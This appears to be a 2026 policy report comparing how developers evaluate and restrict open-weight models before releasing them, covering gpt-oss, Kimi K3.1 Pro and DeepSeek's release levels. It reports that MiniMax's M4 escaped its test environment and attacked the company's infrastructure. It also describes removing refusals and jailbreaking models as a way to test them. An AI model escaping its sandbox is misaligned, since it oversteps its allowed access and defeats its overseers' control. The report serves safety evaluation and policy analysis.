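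OpenAI's second argument compared gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below High. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice test of obscure knowledge and did worse on the other internal biology tests, so OpenAI reasoned that gpt-oss was below High too. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 with its refusals removed, so that refusals would not lower its scores. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on OpenAI's earlier decision about o3 being right. The margin below High was also thin. OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025, a month before it released gpt-oss.

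For the second question, about other open-weight models, OpenAI ran the biology tests on DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It started with DeepSeek's model and added the other two when they came out during the testing. Both did well enough to support the conclusion that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier. A few weeks earlier, the evidence for that conclusion might have been weaker. Any test based on marginal risk has this weakness, because its result depends on which models are already available.

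OpenAI used jailbreaks to get past the other companies' models' refusals, but it did not fine-tune those models or give them the same web tools as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this understates what those models could do in the worst case. It raises gpt-oss's scores relative to theirs and so makes the release look riskier, which is the right direction for a safety test to err in.

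OpenAI's summary of the results is a little stronger than the evidence. OpenAI answers no to its second question because at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most tests. But OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that the release may add a small amount of new biological capability. Both the original and the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the other open-weight models by a statistically significant margin on TroubleshootingBench, which measures the skill on which OpenAI's case against a High rating depends. The conclusion may still be right, but the summary should have included this exception.

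SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests. Averaged over four sets of questions, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about as well as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. SecureBio finished its tests before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking were released, so the evidence that those two had caught up comes only from OpenAI.

### Hacking

OpenAI used two kinds of hacking test. In capture-the-flag challenges, taken from public competitions, the model has to break into a program or decode a message to find a hidden piece of text. In cyber ranges, it has to plan and carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded.

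Fine-tuning gpt-oss for hacking improved its score on the professional-level challenges by an amount within the margin of error, leaving it three percentage points below o3. On the five cyber ranges, no model, including o3, completed any scenario unaided. When OpenAI gave the models hints, they still solved nothing according to the model card, but Wallace and colleagues report a few successes. Their paper used a slightly earlier version of gpt-oss, which may explain the difference.

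Wallace and colleagues explain why the extra training achieved so little. In biology, most of the gain had come from removing refusals and adding web access. Neither could help much with hacking, because the original gpt-oss never refused the tasks and web access provided useful information only 4% of the time. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work through long tasks, and a few hundred hacking exercises did not fix these habits.

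They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching copies of open-source software for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably could not, because hundreds of failures would attract attention. This estimate is useful to defenders, and a single pass-or-fail result would not have provided it.

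Wallace and colleagues had no human baseline for hacking, but they expected that a professional could complete all the cyber ranges and most of the challenges. They write that a determined attacker might achieve more than their training did, because they used fairly simple tools and small sets of examples, which included no previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI's model card describes the hacking results as likely lower bounds for similar reasons.

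Such results go out of date quickly. In August 2025 OpenAI's models, including gpt-oss, could not complete a simulated attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that its closed model Astra had reached Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many kinds of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without a human directing the individual stages. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, one with similar abilities could arrive around spring 2027. Its developer would need a much harder test than the one gpt-oss failed.

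### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its fine-tuning method: METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models; SecureBio; and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied AI hacking. OpenAI gave them a draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and method, and an hour to question its researchers. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, including nine of the highly urgent ones.

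Some of the changes were substantial. OpenAI added training data on fixing laboratory procedures, the model's weakest skill, and a test of that skill with answers that were not online. It also updated an old virology test and tried a stronger method of choosing between possible actions in the hacking tests. Other changes made the results easier to check by specifying who the human experts were, describing the attacker's likely costs more clearly, and separating tasks the model refused from tasks it could not do.

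OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations and explained why:

- The reviewers wanted it to apply the stronger selection method to all its tests. OpenAI had tried this in some of them and expected little gain from rerunning the rest.
- They wanted it to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because the test covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap.
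- They wanted a comparison of how much open models could add where closed ones refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its harmless stand-in tasks, so the comparison would reveal little.

The dispute over ProtocolQA bears directly on OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss was below High, because every model failed that test and OpenAI counted the failure as evidence. If the test is a poor guide to real laboratory work, that evidence is weaker. OpenAI published the objection, so readers can judge it for themselves, but it does not list the eight less urgent recommendations that it also declined.

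In the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise the whole approach for being tied to OpenAI's internal framework, depending on a moving target and lacking external oversight. The first two points are fair. The third needs a qualification, because outsiders saw the method and improved it, though they advised only on how to test and had no say in the release. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group judged the results.

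In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two versions of gpt-oss adapted to sort content according to a policy the user writes. OpenAI did not repeat the worst-case fine-tuning, explaining in the accompanying report that the earlier results still applied because the new models had received no extra training data on biology or cybersecurity. This reasoning is sensible for a light adaptation of an existing model, but it would not justify skipping the tests on a new one.

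### Meta, Google and Amazon

The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with testing whether Llama 4 could help malicious actors with chemical and biological weapons, but notes that Meta disclosed neither the scope nor the methods of those tests. Meta disclosed somewhat more about its hacking tests, including the kinds of harm it considered and how it built the tests. The institute's table has no entries for Llama 4 on AI research or deceptive behaviour. Özcan and colleagues found that Meta's safety framework at the time contained no commitment to publish anything.

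Meta made a clearer claim about its latest open-weight model but still gave few details at launch. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced on 15 October that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". The announcement has no safety figures and refers readers to the model card for detailed results. It promises a full evaluation report "soon", so Meta released the weights, which it cannot recall, before publishing that report.

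Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the weights would be open, and reported strong safeguards in the categories it measured. This training should reduce casual misuse, but it offers much less protection against someone who retrains the model, as OpenAI showed by retraining gpt-oss until it refused almost nothing. Meta's announcement recommends software for training Muse Spark Open further, so Meta plainly expects people to alter it. Yet the announcement does not mention testing an altered version, and the claim about thresholds is hard to interpret without knowing whether Meta did so.

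Google's March 2025 technical report on Gemma 3 describes some capability testing. Google used multiple-choice questions to test the model's knowledge of biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, ran a separate test for chemical ones, and judged that knowledge to be low. Low knowledge is better evidence of safety than a high refusal rate, because fine-tuning a model to stop refusing does not teach it biology. But an attacker can make up for some missing knowledge by giving the model web access, which accounted for part of the improvement in OpenAI's biology tests.

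Google's tests of its closed models went further. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Future of Life Institute lists open-ended questioning by experts as well as multiple-choice tests, hacking challenges at three levels of difficulty, and research-engineering tasks with human baselines. Google could apply these methods to its open-weight models too. Closed models are usually stronger, which is a reason to test them more, but unlike open weights, they can be withdrawn if the tests miss something.

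Amazon (2026) published detailed comparisons of Ergo's usefulness when it released the model on 1 December 2026. Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 71.2%. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, Ergo scored 21.3% and Astra 67.9%. Ergo's lead on DeepSWE therefore does not show that it is as dangerous as Astra, and even a thorough set of ordinary benchmarks cannot replace a test of hacking or biology.

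The same comparison suggests that not every open-weight release needs as much testing as gpt-oss received. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 3.7% on DeepSWE in Amazon's runs and zero on several other tests. A short test may be enough to show that a model so far behind others that anyone can already download adds little hacking risk. It would not be enough for Ergo, which Amazon ranks first or second among open-weight models on its coding tests.

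### Chinese developers

The technical report DeepSeek published with R1 in January 2025 had no section on safety. It mentioned safety training mainly to explain a weak score. R1 did worse than an earlier DeepSeek model on a set of factual questions in Chinese because it had learned to refuse some of them. The report described in detail how DeepSeek trained the model to reason, but did not state whether the company had tested it for dangerous capabilities.

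DeepSeek published its first safety evaluation in September 2025, in a revised version of the R1 paper in *Nature*. The company tested the model on public safety benchmarks and its own questions, and tried to jailbreak it. It rated R1's safety as moderate, about the same as an older version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better when R1 ran behind DeepSeek's filters. Reporting both results was good practice, since only the result without filters applies to someone who downloads the weights.

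In the paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, that better reasoning could make such plans more practical, and that others could fine-tune away the model's protections. The evaluation measured how often R1 gave harmful answers, but it did not set a threshold for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or estimate what a fine-tuned R1 could do. It also came eight months after the weights, too late to inform the decision to release them.

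The Future of Life Institute's table from two months later, adapted below, is a useful cross-check. "No" means the institute entered "Not Mentioned" for that company. The column on weights was added for this report.

| Company and model | Weights | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | AI research | Deception and misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
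| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Closed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Closed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open | Yes, without details | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Open | No | No | No | No |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Open | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Closed | No | No | No | No |

The three Chinese companies have no entry for any of the four dangers. The only positive detail is that Z.ai ran its final safety tests on the released version of GLM-4.6. This matters because results from an earlier version may not apply, but it does not show what Z.ai tested for. The blanks for R1 are consistent with the *Nature* paper, which covered harmful answers, not dangerous capabilities.

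A company's nationality and a model's openness both seem to matter to how much testing is reported, but the table's eight models are too few to separate the two. The American companies with the fullest entries were describing closed models, while Meta, the only American company represented by an open-weight model, has the least detailed entry of that group. Had the institute judged OpenAI on gpt-oss instead of GPT-5, the table would have contained an open-weight model with detailed evaluations. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was also closed, but it had no reported tests.

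The contrast was clearest in the weeks after the gpt-oss release. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. The companies may have run tests and kept the results private, but outsiders could not tell whether they had.

The table is now a year old, and DeepSeek and Z.ai have since released much stronger models. Z.ai, which was silent in 2025, co-wrote the 2026 risk-management framework with Concordia AI, but a framework is no substitute for test results. AISI has measured the hacking ability of DeepSeek V4-Pro, and Epoch AI has done the same for GLM-5.3, but their scores can't show what the developers knew when they released the weights.

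## Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in an open-weight model has to deal with it in the weights before publishing them. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the knowledge in place, as OpenAI showed when it retrained gpt-oss.

In training-data filtering, the developer removes material on a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model learns less about it. If someone later removes the model's refusals, it will answer questions on that subject but will have less knowledge to draw on.

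Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when they process trillions of words and word fragments of general text. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, so pretraining is the natural stage at which to filter the data. A program scans the documents and discards those on the dangerous subject, and the developer trains the model on the rest. The developer may not discover that the filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

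### How well filtering survives later training

The most encouraging results are in biology. Two teams reported in 2025 that filtering the pretraining data significantly reduced what models knew about topics related to biological weapons. Casper and colleagues, who review this work, add that such methods make it harder to teach open-weight models harmful behaviour from a few examples. Restoring the knowledge should therefore take more data and effort than removing refusals. Kyle O'Brien, the review's second author, also led one of the two studies, though the review covers failures as well as successes.

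Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, including filtering, so the realistic aim is to increase how much of both is needed. Web access can also supply some of the missing knowledge.

One of the failures was at OpenAI, where, according to the review, Wallace and colleagues found that a form of filtering did not work on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on the details of the filter, but they can't easily compare developers' filters because model cards often leave out how much data the developer removed and how much computing power it used to do so.

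The breadth of the filter seems to matter most. Removing data on an entire field of science or engineering gives more durable protection than removing a niche topic, perhaps because a model can work out a narrow missing piece from related material. Filtering out toxic text also does not reliably prevent toxic behaviour. A durable filter therefore has to remove a lot of data, some of it useful. O'Brien's team used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model on filtering, but its filter also discarded many harmless documents.

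Dangerous knowledge is harder to isolate in hacking than in biology. Finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it, and both depend on ordinary programming skill. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. But the filtering that Chinese developers announced in autumn 2026 was aimed at hacking, where research support for filtering is weakest.

### Moonshot's filtered and unfiltered versions

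Moonshot made the most informative of these disclosures when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Maier (2026) reports in the newsletter article *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot scaled up the later stages of training. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data, which a model processes after pretraining, and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. To measure the effect, it also trained a version without these cuts.

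Moonshot built its test from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the software's usual protections turned on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It then has three attempts to make the target run any code the attacker chooses (arbitrary code execution). AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) gives the scores of the two versions, and Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) adds Moonshot's results for two other models.

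| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved, if the test had 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

Filtering lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, or about 10.5% of the unfiltered version's score, and so doubled the share of tasks the model could not solve, from 9.5% to 19.0%. The released model is still very good at writing exploits. The unfiltered version gained 57.2 points over K3 and the filtered version gained 47.7, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained after Moonshot removed the security data. Some of that may come from material the filter missed, but more likely exploit-writing draws mainly on the general coding skill that Moonshot kept on purpose.

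The effect may even be too small to distinguish from chance. Neither Maier nor the two news reports give the number of tasks, but 21 is the smallest number that fits all four scores (multiples of 21 also fit). If there were 21 tasks, the measured effect would be two tasks, a difference that could easily arise by chance. K3.1 Pro's lead over K3 would be ten tasks, which is much harder to explain by chance. Moonshot could resolve this by publishing the number of tasks and the results of repeated runs.

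An unpublished test is most useful for a comparison like this one, in which a company gives two versions of a model the same tasks and tools, because the difficulty of the tasks then matters less. Such a test is a poor guide to how dangerous the released model is in absolute terms. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, for example, but in July NIST found that K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 samples in a different exploit test. Moonshot's tasks may be easier, or its hints more helpful.

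Anyone can download the released version from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face and test it. Only Moonshot has the unfiltered version, so outsiders can't check the 90.5% figure or find out whether the filter affected the model's other hacking skills or reduced its ordinary coding ability. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, but that comparison doesn't include the unfiltered version.

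A bigger weakness is that Moonshot AI made the cuts after K3 had been trained. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, and leaving security data out of the later training does not remove what K3 had already learned. The promising biology results came from filtering the pretraining data, so they are weak evidence that Moonshot's cuts will last. Maier mentions no experiment in which Moonshot retrained the released version to see how quickly the missing skill returned. Security tasks had been one source of that skill, so an attacker might recover it by training the model on similar tasks, though fine-tuning a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is expensive.

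Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would push hacking ability beyond that of any existing model, but it did not promise that K3.1 Pro would be harmless. It said the model remained behind closed models that had been available to the public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, removing dangerous knowledge lowered K3.1 Pro's score from just above that of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash to just below it.

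### The UK tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 8 December the UK institute published the first detailed outside evidence on what the filtered model could do. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the filtered model with Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new cyber ranges, or simulated networks. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results for each range.

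| Range | Set-up | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Starts inside a small company network with antivirus and other basic protections | Completed 3 of 10 attempts; reached step 20 of 23 on average | Completed 2 of 10; reached step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | Starts outside, without a password, facing one vulnerable website | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none; reached step 21 of 23 at best |
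| Zero Energy | A well-secured network with no known way in | Completed none of 12 | Completed none of 12 |

K3.1 Pro therefore matched a model that had been among the most capable closed models less than six months earlier, even though Moonshot had removed the security data. Each successful run on the second range cost about $42. AISI had to use a version of Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled, but it ran K3.1 Pro as released, and the model refused none of the tasks. By Moonshot's figures, the filter slightly reduced the model's skill at exploits, but it did not make the model refuse to attack networks.

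These results don't contradict Moonshot's. AISI did not test exploit development, the skill that Moonshot measured, and it had no unfiltered version to compare. Without the filtering, K3.1 Pro might have done better on the ranges or the same. The networks also had no defenders watching them, and 10 to 12 attempts are too few to reveal modest differences between models.

Results on the ranges support Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro trails the best closed models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into Zero Energy in every run they completed. But staying behind the best closed models, as Moonshot promises, is a weak guarantee while those models keep improving, because a developer could do so with every release and still publish a much more dangerous model each time. AISI found that the gap between open-weight and closed models had stayed broadly the same since July, while open-weight models had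 become more capable.

### Tencent, Alibaba and MiniMax

Three other Chinese companies announced restrictions in November and December, with less evidence of their effect.

| Model | What the company removed or restricted | Measured effect | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Hy4 | Training data on exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing | No figures; Tencent reported no sign of increased risk | Weights promised; Tencent has published those of a smaller version |
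| Alibaba Qwen4-Max | Training data aimed at attack skills | No figures | Closed |
| MiniMax M4 | Some capabilities, by an unstated method | No figures | Restricted public version; selected Chinese institutions can get the restricted capabilities |

Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that the subjects Tencent removed from Hy4's training included reverse engineering and penetration testing. Reverse engineering means working out how a program functions from its finished form, and penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Reuters' reporting, adds that Tencent still trained the model to find flaws and help fix them. Defensive skills are hard to separate from offensive ones here, since an attacker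 also has to find a flaw before exploiting it.

According to InternetUA, Tencent's security staff tested Hy4 and saw no sign that it increased the risk of hacking. They also concluded that it could not make harmful biological experiments much easier. Without scores, a description of the tests or a model for comparison, readers can't tell what "increased" means. Moonshot's 81.0% is far more useful for judging the risk, although it looks more alarming than Tencent's reassurance.

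When it launched Hy4 on 4 November, Tencent (2026) promised to publish the weights and system cards "in the coming days". InternetUA reports that the company also promised to publish its safety test results. Two weeks later Tencent published the weights of Hy4 flash, a smaller model with about 224 billion parameters. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026) mentions deployment materials and a licence, but not a safety report or weights for the full Hy4. The article is a short news item, so it doesn't rule out that Tencent published a safety report elsewhere.

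The report would matter a good deal for Hy4 flash because Tencent also released a base version for others to train further. Base models usually have little or no training to refuse requests, so the filter would be one of the few protections in the weights. Tencent announced the filtering for Hy4. To tell whether it also protects Hy4 flash, the smaller model, users would need to know whether the two models shared training data and at which stage Tencent applied the filter.

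Alibaba needed filtering less because it can monitor how people use Qwen4-Max and close their accounts, though filtering still offers some protection if someone jailbreaks the model or steals its weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that Alibaba kept training data on finding and fixing software flaws, as Tencent did. The company added safety training for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but Stan mentions no filtering for them. That may be adequate for a closed model, but it would be a poor choice for an open one, because filtering has worked best in biology and safety training is the easiest safeguard for a downloader to undo.

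MiniMax described the most alarming abilities. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that MiniMax's M4 broke modern encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks. M4 also found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code, and combined flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company strengthened its defences as a result, then restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version and offered them separately to a small number of approved research institutions in China.

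Ma does not explain how MiniMax restricted the public version, though the protection depends largely on the method. M4 showed these abilities during reinforcement learning and testing, so at least one version of the model had already acquired them. If MiniMax then trained the public version to refuse, someone with the weights could probably undo that training. Training a separate version without the relevant data would be safer, and restrictions on MiniMax's servers would not apply to downloaded weights. A developer can name its method without giving attackers much help.

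Limiting the fuller version to Chinese institutions also leaves out foreign maintainers of the open-source software in which M4 found flaws. China's government may be part of the reason for the limit. AsiaOne reports that in October the government proposed restricting exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities.

### What filtering costs defenders

The subjects that Tencent removed are part of everyday computer security work. Security teams reverse-engineer malicious software to learn what it does, and companies pay for penetration tests. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A model that can't write a working exploit is less useful to these organisations, because an exploit is often the clearest proof that a flaw is serious enough to fix. A broad biology filter would similarly remove virology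 knowledge useful to a vaccine laboratory that wants to run a model on its own computers.

Losing the skill affects some users more than others, because a well-funded attacker can train it back into a model, while the IT department of a small company almost certainly won't. However, an unskilled attacker is in much the same position as the IT department. Filtering is therefore easier to justify when the main worry is large numbers of unskilled attackers rather than a few capable groups. Moonshot's 9.5-point cut probably did little to harm defenders and, for the same reason, little to hinder attackers.

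Defenders would lose less if developers gave vetted ones a fuller version of the model. MiniMax does this for a few institutions, and Mistral gave red-teamers a version of Large 4 with expanded cyber capabilities before releasing the weights. Moonshot already has an unfiltered K3.1 Pro and could offer it as a hosted service, with checks on who uses it.

Moonshot also has good reason to keep its test tasks private. They involve recent flaws in common software, and some computers will still be running unpatched versions. Publishing the tasks with working solutions would give attackers ready-made exploits. Other developers could also train their models on the tasks, which would make later scores unreliable.

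Moonshot could still publish the number of tasks, the age of the flaws, the tools the model had and the variation between runs. It could also let a body such as AISI run the test on both versions under a confidentiality agreement. That would allow an outside check of the unfiltered score without giving attackers the tasks or the more capable model.

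## Written conditions for publishing weights

Moonshot, Tencent and MiniMax each described how they had limited one model. On the evening of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published general rules for deciding whether to release a model's weights at all. The 12-page document, the *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, appeared in the Transparency Center on the company's website but was no longer there by the next day.

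A year earlier, DeepSeek had no entry for any of the four dangers in the Future of Life Institute's table, so the rules were a large step for the company. DeepSeek defended open release in the document and did not present the rules as a retreat from open weights. National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), reports that DeepSeek described the policy as an internal framework. DeepSeek gave the public a summary, and its working version may be more detailed.

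Guancha (观察者网), a Shanghai news site, reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the document was missing on 4 December. It printed pictures of the Transparency Center page from both days and worked from copies of the document that social media users had saved. The article gives no explanation from DeepSeek, and it is unclear whether the company has since explained the removal or restored the file. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), an unsigned article of 6 December, still treats the policy as current and does not mention the removal. DeepSeek may have wanted to correct the text or may have had second thoughts. Until it explains, the rules are best read as what it was prepared to commit to on 3 December, since they may no longer be in force.

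### Four risk areas and two release channels

DeepSeek assesses each model in four areas. The table below gives Guancha's descriptions of the first three, and *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (Zhao 赵, 2026) defines the fourth, loss of control.

| Area | What DeepSeek looks for |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The ability to carry out large-scale attacks |
| Chemical and biological risks | Help that makes a weapon easier to design, develop, obtain, release or spread |
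| Harmful manipulation | Persuasion or deception that could sway large populations or people who make major decisions |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down the model; signs include copying or improving itself, deceiving people, resisting changes to its goals and seeking power |

In each area, the testers have to answer three questions in order: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Liu (刘, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that the second question is included because DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to. This distinction makes sense for a hosted model but is less reassuring for an open-weight one, because someone who downloads the weights can train the tendency into it.

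DeepSeek offers models both as downloadable weights and as a hosted service on its website and API, and it assesses the risks of each separately. Approval for the hosted service does not carry over to the weights, according to ChinaTechNews. The main reason to assess them separately is that the filters on DeepSeek's servers are a safeguard only for people who use those servers.

For the same reason, a model intended for open release must undergo guardrail-free testing, in which DeepSeek switches off the service-layer guardrails and runs the tests again. Zhao, Liu and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) all describe this as a requirement for every open-weight candidate. But the fullest account of the document, Cheng's (程) *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), lists it among the extra conditions for stronger models. Most likely, every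 candidate takes the test, and a stronger model cannot get approval without it.

Guardrail-free testing shows how a model behaves as downloaded, with its refusals still in place. It is a weaker test than the worst-case fine-tuning OpenAI did on gpt-oss, because a model could pass it by refusing to answer. The policy, as Cheng, Zhao and Guancha describe it, does not require removing refusals before testing, which is probably its most serious technical gap.

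### Levels L1 to L3

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading models that companies offer only through controlled access, such as an API. Based on this comparison, it places the model at one of three levels.

| Level | Where the model stands in that risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
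| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, guardrail-free testing, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | Red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally, and approval by the ethics committee |

The scheme assigns a model a separate level in each of the four areas, regardless of its overall ranking. This is a strength, because a model that trails the frontier on most benchmarks can still lead in one dangerous skill, which an average would hide. A model could be L1 in biology and L3 in cyberattacks, in which case the stricter conditions should decide whether its weights are released.

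At L2, DeepSeek must prioritise safeguards that still work after release. This favours filtering the training data over adding filters on a server, although the policy does not require DeepSeek to filter for any particular subject. DeepSeek must also consider a staged release, which would resemble Mistral's hosted preview of Large 4, but it does not have to carry one out.

L2 will probably matter more in practice than L3, which has attracted the most attention. Open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, so a new DeepSeek model is much more likely to beat the best open-weight model than the best closed one. The L3 rule also applies only to weights, so DeepSeek could offer an L3 model on its own servers if it judged the remaining risk there acceptable.

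### Red lines and safety margins

The levels depend on what other companies have released. The red-line analysis is meant to assess whether the model could contribute to a harm that DeepSeek considers unacceptable, regardless of how it compares with other models. Guancha reports that DeepSeek took its five red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each red line combines the setting in which the model runs, the source of the threat and the ability that makes the harm possible. A hypothetical example is a novice with web access and a downloaded copy of a model that can correct mistakes in the production of a toxin.

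DeepSeek estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and compares it with the red line. For each type of harm, it records how severe and how likely the harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and how much the model adds to the risk. This includes both the marginal contribution, which is what this one release adds, and the cumulative contribution, which takes account of how risk builds up.

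At L3, DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the analysis shows a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line. The accounts of the policy don't specify how large the margin must be, and according to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. This is understandable given that there is no good unit for measuring how close a model is to causing a catastrophe, but it leaves the experts to decide what counts as "a sufficient margin". Cheng also lists how to measure the margin among the problems the policy leaves open.

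If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (Ifeng Tech 凤凰网科技, 2026) lists the alternatives: pausing the release, switching to another version of the model or removing the dangerous ability. Moonshot chose removal for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and its results suggest that this may achieve little late in training.

### The ethics committee

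A new AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee decides whether to publish L2 and L3 weights. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary, so their involvement is optional.

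Mixing departments helps because a lawyer or security engineer may see a problem that the model's builders missed. But the product and model teams have an interest in releasing their work, and management has to consider how a delay would affect the company's position against competitors. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek requires the teams that test models to be independent of those that manage releases. This should protect the test results from pressure, but not the release decision that follows.

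The committee also oversees the policy, reviews major changes to it and receives reports on risk assessments and serious incidents. The same insiders can therefore apply a rule and agree to relax it. DeepSeek is not unusual in relying on an internal body, since OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which judged the gpt-oss results, is also internal. Outsiders can check the committee's reasoning only to the extent that DeepSeek publishes it.

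### What DeepSeek would publish and what it would keep

DeepSeek promised a model card with every release of a general-purpose model, and a technical report where appropriate. Each would contain a statement that DeepSeek had assessed the model under the policy. The table separates what DeepSeek promised to publish, by Cheng's account, from what it promised only to record.

| Subject | In the model card or technical report | Recorded, with no promise to publish |
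|---|---|---|
| The model | Version, date, architecture, size, licence, intended uses and known limits | |
| Training data | A description, including the handling of personal information | |
| Tests | The risk areas covered and a summary of results, including outside evaluations | Full results |
| Risk estimate | Key conclusions | Severity, likelihood, uncertainty, marginal contribution and cumulative contribution |
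| Decision | Reasons that support the release | The safety margin for an L3 model |

A card that fulfilled this promise would be far better than the report DeepSeek published with R1, which had no safety section. The reasons for the decision would be the most valuable item, because to give them DeepSeek would have to connect its test results to it.

The commitment is weak because it promises only a "summary", which DeepSeek could provide in one sentence stating that the model had passed tests in four areas and remained below the red lines. The promised contents do not include the level that the model received in each area, the models in the reference groups or the number of test tasks. Without those, a reader could not tell whether DeepSeek had released an ordinary L1 model or an L3 model with a thin margin. Outsiders most need the analysis for an L3 model, but in that case the policy refers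 only to an internal record.

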